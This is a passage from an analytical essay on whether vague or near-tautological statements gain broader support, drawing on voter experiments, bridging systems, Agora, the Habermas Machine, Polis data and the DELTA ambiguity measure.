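In these experiments, respondents saw exactly which positions a vague candidate might hold. Tiemann calls this risk and distinguishes it from uncertainty, where voters don't know the possible positions or can't attach probabilities to them. To test uncertainty, he also described parties in words. One had been either "left-liberal" or "center-right" but had avoided clear positions, and another was internally divided. He found that this kind of uncertainty tends to drive voters away, although a known range of positions does not.

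However, the descriptions may have repelled voters for other reasons. A party that avoids clear positions may seem evasive, and a divided party may seem incapable of governing. Tiemann included such causes in the descriptions because real voters rarely encounter vagueness without an explanation. A collective statement has no party leader to look evasive, so the effect might be smaller in a vote on statements.

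Studies with realistic political material give mixed results. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the campaign for the 2020 Democratic nomination. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals, and it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents. Tiemann also describes a 2023 study by Nasr, who showed statements on European integration to 22,000 people in fourteen countries. Unclear statements could win in many settings, but the effect depended on the kind of unclarity and on the competition between the parties.

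A survey experiment from the summer of 2024 tested wording close to a near-tautology. Its 4,277 US participants read about a fictional state politician from the party they preferred. Some read a clear promise on corporate tax breaks that matched their opinion. Others read that he supported taxes on large companies "that help our economy to grow and create new jobs", which hardly anyone would oppose. Participants then learned how he had voted on a bill and rated him from 0 to 10. If he had voted as they wished, he scored about 6.7 after either statement. If he had voted against their wishes, he scored higher after the vague statement (4.9) than after the clear promise (4.4). But participants rated him only after learning about his vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have endorsed the vague statement.

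### Who will fill in the text

People who vote on a collective statement may also expect somebody to turn it into a decision. Suppose the minimum wage is $12 and Gwen, who is risk-averse, wants it to be $15. She endorses a statement if she expects it to improve on the current wage. If her utility is −d², where d is the distance in dollars from $15, the current wage is worth −9 to her and "$17" is worth −4, so she endorses "$17".

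A drafter weakens the text to "between $15 and $19" and leaves the figure to a commission. Gwen thinks the commission will choose $15 if its members share her view and $19 if they don't. If q is the probability that they share it, the weaker text is worth −16(1 − q) to her. She votes for it only if this exceeds −9, which requires q to be above 0.44. If she thinks q is 0.3, the text is worth −11.2 and she votes against it, even though it follows from a text she supports. If the organiser then announces that people she trusts will set the figure, she may vote for the same text.

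Experiments by Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that voters trust vague candidates from their own party to share their views. Respondents guessed where a vague candidate really stood. On average, partisans placed a candidate from their own party 0.32 scale points closer to themselves than the middle of the candidate's range. They placed a candidate from the other party 0.11 points further away than the middle, which was not a statistically reliable difference. Without party labels, respondents' guesses showed no reliable bias in either direction.

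This asymmetry explains how vagueness can gain votes even if nobody likes risk. Support for a candidate from the respondent's own party rose by 5.3 percentage points when the candidate became vague, while gains and losses cancelled out for a candidate from the opposing party. Tolvanen (2024), in *On political ambiguity and anti-median platforms*, likewise finds in a theoretical model that ambiguity can win support when candidates' preferences are correlated with voters'. A voter who expects the candidate to share her preferences has less reason to demand a precise promise.

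If the same holds for collective statements, a vague text should get more support when participants expect their own side to interpret it. Both sides may endorse the same text because each expects to control the decision, as Kim and Lars did with "$15 or $20". A text with no known author or interpreter would not get this advantage. If participants believe that nobody will act on the statement, they no longer need to fear a hostile interpreter and have one less reason to reject weak wording.

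## Evidence from systems that put statements to a vote

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) lists the promotion of "generic, broadly appealing but insubstantial content" among the risks of bridging systems (systems designed to find common ground) that use language models. The paper draws on advice from more than 70 technologists and civil society experts, but it gives no data on how often this happens.

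In 2021 Meta began a large trial of bridging, in which it ranked Facebook comments partly by "diverse engagement", so that a comment moved up when people unlike one another responded to it positively. In internal experiments, this reduced polarising content, views of bullying comments and violations of Facebook's rules. Users described the political comments that did well as "healthier" and "good for the community". But a comment such as "thanks for sharing, everyone" would do well on all these measures, so the results can't show whether the ranking favoured comments with less content.

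Some bridging systems score comments without counting support. Google's Perspective service rates the tone of comments and can score them for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoned argument. The near-tautology argument doesn't apply to such a score, because it doesn't depend on participants' endorsement. A friendly question that proposes nothing could still score well, and Goldberg and colleagues expect some users to post sarcastic comments that imitate curiosity.

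### Students competing for predicted support

Ravi and colleagues measured both support and quality. The 44 students who used Agora wrote policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. They could revise a policy as often as they liked, and those whose policies received the most predicted support won $50. Some students saw the full interface, where they could hear the interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only how predicted support changed.

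The scoring guide, which contains the remark that "the wage should be fair" may be popular but poor, gives each statement a quality score of

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P)/3.

V is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense. S measures specificity from 0 to 3, J measures how clearly the statement gives a reason, from 0 to 2, and P is 1 if the statement acknowledges a competing concern. "The wage should be fair" would presumably score 0. One of the guide's examples, "Raise the minimum wage to $15 because workers cannot afford basic necessities", scores 2 for specificity and 2 for justification, or 0.56 overall.

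| | Full interface | Predicted support only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted support by the end | about 70–75% | about 70–75% |
| Overall quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Specificity (0 to 3) | 1.68 | 1.57 |
| Justification (0 to 2) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Acknowledges other views (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Ravi and colleagues conclude that quality and popularity are different, because the second group's statements were worse but got the same support. But about 0.09 of the 0.11 difference in quality comes from acknowledging other views. The two groups' statements were almost equally specific, so the comparison is little evidence of whether emptier statements attract more support.

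The level of specificity is more informative. These students could write anything, including a tautology, and had a financial incentive to write whatever scored best. Their average specificity was about halfway between a bare direction, such as "minimum wage should be raised", and a concrete figure. If the model's predictions had satisfied the weakening premise, a tautology would have scored at least as well as any other draft. Perhaps few students tried one, or the model gave it a lower score. The averages are consistent with either explanation, and they cover all of a student's drafts rather than only the best-scoring ones.

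It is also unclear how well the model predicts support for weak statements. Ravi and colleagues checked its predictions against the interviewees' own positions on two specific policies, one of them a federal minimum wage of $30, and found it 82% accurate. They report no such check for platitudes.

Some students tried to gain support by being less clear. One who saw only the numbers described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". The student who thought it better to say less gave almost the opposite advice. Extra words can obscure a statement without making it logically weaker, so the two students may have been exploiting different weaknesses in the scoring.

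The topic also mattered. On a separate 0 to 100 scale for specificity and actionability, statements by students with the full interface averaged 67.9 on the minimum wage but only 44.0 on hiring. The other students' statements averaged 61.9 and 41.7. Ravi and colleagues suggest that the students knew more about wages, although fatigue may have contributed, because everyone wrote about wages first. It is also easy to include a number in a wage policy. Competition for support may therefore produce concrete proposals on one topic and general ones on another.

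### The forerunner of the Habermas Machine

In Agora, people write the statements and a model predicts the support. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues also had a model write the statements, then asked participants what they thought of them. Their system later developed into the Habermas Machine.

In groups of four or five, people in the UK each wrote a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" A language model used these opinions to draft 16 statements. A second model, the reward model, predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The participants then rated the chosen statement from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality.

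The researchers trained the drafting model on earlier statements that participants had given an average quality rating of 6 or more. They did not select these statements for agreement, because they wanted the drafts to express a variety of positions. If people consider platitudes poor in quality, this training would make them rarer among the drafts. The reward model would then have few platitudes to rank, even if it tended to rank them highly.

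People preferred the system's statements to those of models without this training more than 70% of the time. In 40.8% of the rounds where the group started out divided, every member at least partly agreed with the same statement.

Bakker and colleagues print a randomly chosen statement from a divisive round about speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another was mostly content with the present limits, and a third wanted some of the lower limits reduced and better enforced. In the system's statement, the group considers the current limits appropriate but wants stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving fast. This is not a near-tautology, because it goes against what the first participant asked for and contains two demands.

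Bakker and colleagues tested whether people were agreeing with generic text by sometimes leaving one or two members' opinions out of the model's input without telling anyone. If the statements had been bland enough to please everybody, the excluded members should have agreed with them as much as the others did. Instead, the members whose opinions were included rated their agreement 0.47 points higher (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They also rated quality 0.10 points higher, but that difference was not reliable. The difference in agreement shows that the statements reflected the particular opinions the model was given.

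However, a weak statement can pass this test. Suppose a model is given the opinions of people who want $12 and $15 but not that of someone who wants $20. The statement "$12 or $15" would please the first two and annoy the third, producing a large gap, even though it is weaker than either demand. A gap of half a point could also arise if a mostly generic paragraph contained one sentence that suited the included members. A gap is evidence that the statements weren't tautologies, which would produce none, but it doesn't measure how much they ruled out.

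Bakker and colleagues also compared several formulas for combining the predictions, including the average, the minimum and the product. They found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest agreement with the resulting statements. This is consistent with the near-tautology argument, since a tautology in the pool would win under every formula. But the formulas would also give similar results if the same informative draft usually suited both the majority and the minority. Bakker and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, because choosing by the average had already raised the agreement of the least satisfied members.

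### How people rated the Habermas Machine's statements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. The new system turned the predicted ratings into rankings and added a second round. After ranking the first statements, the participants wrote critiques of the winner. The machine used these critiques to write revised statements, which the participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

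The participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, less biased and more informative. According to the paper's published summary, external judges also rated the machine's statements as more informative. These judges did not belong to the groups, so they had less reason to call a statement informative just because it contained their own opinion.

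Informativeness is closely related to the near-tautology argument, but these ratings only compare statements with those written by human mediators, who were also trying to please everyone and may have written bland statements themselves. A statement can therefore be more informative than theirs and still leave most of the question open.

Tessler and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to participants' endorsement. Choosing drafts by predicted support therefore worked as intended, and people still found the results informative. This counts against the idea that any selection for support quickly leads to empty text, though a small pool of drafts may not contain an empty one that could win.

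Dong and colleagues reproduce a statement from the machine on whether to reduce the number of people in prison. In it, the group supports a reduction and calls for fewer prison sentences and more community-based punishment, with prison as a last resort for people who are a danger to society. The group also concedes that the country may need more prisons to relieve overcrowding. This concession makes the position easier to accept, but anyone who wanted longer sentences for ordinary offenders would still reject it.

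### Measuring ambiguity across thousands of votes

Dong and colleagues used statements from the Habermas Machine and Polis to test the common belief that ambiguous compromise statements win broader support. They expected this to be true because people can agree on the wording and postpone their disputes about what it means in practice.

They call their measure DELTA, for "Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity". As described earlier, a policy's score is the mean of 4x(1 − x) over a set of cases, where x is the raters' average verdict on a case. Each rater's verdict is

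(q + 1 − q′)/2,

where q is 1 if the rater says that the policy permits the case, q′ is 1 if the rater says that it prohibits the case, and each is otherwise 0.

Suppose we treat each verdict as the probability that the rater would allow the case. If we draw two raters at random, their decisions will differ with probability 2x(1 − x). This is at most one half, so Dong and colleagues double it to make the score range from 0 to 1.

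The score for a case is the sum of two parts. One reflects raters who can't tell what the policy implies, and the other reflects raters who contradict each other.

| Verdicts of ten raters | Part from undecided raters | Part from conflicting raters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight 1, two 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Five 1, five 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All one half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the statements from Polis and the Habermas Machine, language models supplied both the cases and the raters. GPT-5 received pairs of similar statements and wrote policy proposals that complied with one statement but violated the other, so the cases focused on points where the two differed. GPT-5 also created 30 stakeholders, in pairs with opposing interests, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered as each stakeholder. With 30 raters, 60 cases and two questions per case, each statement required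 3,600 answers.

Dong and colleagues checked the simulated raters against people on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies. Thirty US adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. The simulated and human scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. The correlation with human scores was much weaker when language models were simply asked how ambiguous each policy was.

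The researchers also built a test in which vague-sounding policies led to agreement about cases and precise-sounding policies led to disagreement. DELTA separated the two types correctly, but the models' direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. An organiser who asks a language model to remove "vague" statements may therefore remove some that everyone would apply the same way.

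### Ambiguity and support in four Polis conversations

One of the four Polis conversations, from 2015, was about how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The other three were part of a 2022 public consultation by Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy. Polis had divided the voters in each conversation into two opinion groups. Dong and colleagues measured a statement's bridging as the lower of the two groups' agreement rates and compared this with the statement's ambiguity. They made the comparison for statements that at least 20% of each group had answered.

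| Conversation | Statements compared | Sizes of the two groups | Relation between ambiguity and bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan | 63 | 410 and 398 | around zero |
| Consumption in Austria | 126 | 540 and 134 | around zero |
| Housing in Austria | 91 | 335 and 705 | around zero |
| Energy in Austria | 133 | 206 and 984 | weakly negative |

Dong and colleagues then repeated the analysis with different minimum levels of participation, from none to 90%. No conversation showed a stable positive relation at any level. In the energy conversation, the rank correlation was negative at every level, and between −0.14 and −0.30 at the levels where it was statistically reliable. They call this only suggestive, since it appeared in one of the four conversations.

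Polis includes passes in the total when it calculates a group's agreement rate, but Dong and colleagues left them out. Statements that people passed on because they were too unclear to judge would therefore lose less under their formula than under Polis's. This makes it more striking that ambiguous statements gained no visible advantage.

Dong and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous statement may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice, and that a statement may need to give a thoughtful, concrete answer to the question to win support from both groups. Gwen reasoned like this when she rejected a wage range because she didn't trust the commission that would choose the figure. The Polis data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because nobody asked the voters why they agreed.

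### Weaker enthusiasm without more opposition

Unlike Polis votes, the Habermas Machine data show how strongly people agreed. The data come from a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents. Dong and colleagues used eight of the assembly's nine questions, including those on the minimum wage, childcare and rejoining the European Union. They left out a question on whether the internet had been good for humanity because it was not about what anyone should do.

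They scored 612 winning statements, then kept the rounds in which at least one member had initially supported the proposal in the question and at least one had opposed it. This left 203 rounds and 1,706 ratings. They ranked the statements on each question from least to most ambiguous before combining the questions, because DELTA scores are comparable only within the same set of cases and raters.

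As statements became more ambiguous, the share of people who strongly agreed with them fell considerably. The combined share who slightly agreed or were neutral rose by about the same amount, while the share who disagreed changed only modestly.

This pattern has different consequences for different scoring rules. The next table uses invented answers from 100 people to illustrate it.

| Answer | Clear statement | Ambiguous statement |
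|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (7) | 30 | 15 |
| Agree (6) | 40 | 40 |
| Slightly agree (5) | 10 | 20 |
| Neutral (4) | 5 | 10 |
| Disagree (2) | 15 | 15 |
| Average rating | 5.50 | 5.15 |
| People who at least slightly agree | 80 | 75 |
| People who do not disagree | 85 | 85 |

The average falls because fifteen people have become less enthusiastic. The number of people who agree falls only by the five who have become neutral, and the number who don't disagree stays the same. If all fifteen had moved to "slightly agree", the number who agree would also have stayed the same, but the average would still have fallen to 5.20.

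The rules can even produce different winners. If six of the people who disagreed with the ambiguous statement came to agree with it slightly, it would have 81 supporters to the clear statement's 80 and would win a yes-or-no vote. Its average rating would rise only to 5.33, so the clear statement would still win if the organiser averaged the ratings.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of ambiguity, and logical weakening may affect enthusiasm differently. If the two had the same effect in this example, the weakening premise would clearly fail for ratings but might nearly hold for yes-or-no votes. An organiser who wanted to discourage weak statements would then have a reason to ask how strongly people agree.

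### What could hide a relation

The Polis results don't rule out a moderate advantage for ambiguous statements. The simulated scores only partly match human ones, and such errors usually make correlations look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between ambiguity, as people would judge it, and bridging is 0.30. If the simulated scores have a correlation of 0.48 with human judgments, and their errors are unrelated to support, the observed correlation should be about 0.30 × 0.48 = 0.14. With 63 to 133 statements, the margin of error is roughly 0.17 to 0.25, so a correlation of that size could easily go undetected in a single conversation. It is less likely to go undetected in all four, and in the energy conversation the correlation was in the opposite direction.

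The figure of 0.48 may also be too optimistic for these topics, because it comes from a single American subject. The simulated raters for the British question about prisons included a Michigan homeowner who worried about property taxes and car theft. In the Polis analysis, the raters judged GPT-5's English translations of statements that participants had voted on in Chinese or German.

The researchers also did not vary the ambiguity of a statement while keeping everything else the same. The ambiguous statements may have been shorter or more extreme than the others, or about less popular ideas. If people who write unclear sentences also tend to make bad proposals, ambiguity will appear to reduce support even if voters don't mind it.

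Dong and colleagues also studied statements that had passed through several filters. Using the Polis moderators' decisions, they excluded roughly half of each set, including off-topic statements and statements without votes. They then removed 27 statements from the Taiwanese conversation, such as "I have used Uber to hail a ride", because these merely described the speaker or the existing services. This was sensible for a measure of what policies permit, but it removed statements that people could accept without committing themselves to any policy. The Habermas Machine statements had each won a vote among the group's members, so any empty drafts that lost are missing. People who write statements for Polis usually have something to propose, so they may seldom write tautologies.

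### The score of a tautology

Even with human raters and no filters, DELTA would not measure logical weakness, because a tautology's score depends on how raters treat cases the statement doesn't address. Dong and colleagues give the example of the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The rule doesn't prohibit this, but some raters may hesitate to say the rule permits it.

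A tautology doesn't settle any case. Suppose the statement is "the minimum wage should be $15 or some other amount" and a proposal would set the wage at $18. In the Polis and Habermas Machine analyses, one question was whether the intention of a proposal "support/is compatible with" the beliefs in the statement, and another was whether it contradicted them. A rater who thinks about compatibility would answer yes to the first and no to the second, for a verdict of (1 + 1 − 0)/2 = 1. A rater who thinks about support might answer no to both, since $18 does nothing to support such an empty belief, for a verdict of (0 + 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5.

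If a share s of the raters think about compatibility and the rest think about support, the average verdict is (1 + s)/2. The tautology's score on every case is then

4 × (1 + s)/2 × (1 − s)/2 = 1 − s².

| Share of raters who treat silence as compatible | DELTA score of the tautology |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 0% | 1 |

The same tautology can therefore receive any score from the lowest possible to the highest. A precise demand such as "the minimum wage should be exactly $15" also scores 0 on proposals that each specify a wage. If raters treat silence as compatible, DELTA gives the same score to a statement that allows only one wage as to a statement that allows any wage.

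A correlation between DELTA and support therefore can't show what happens to support when a drafter weakens a statement. If the tautology won every vote, ambiguity would appear to reduce support when raters scored its silence as 0 and to increase support when they scored it as 1, even though voters behaved the same way in both cases.
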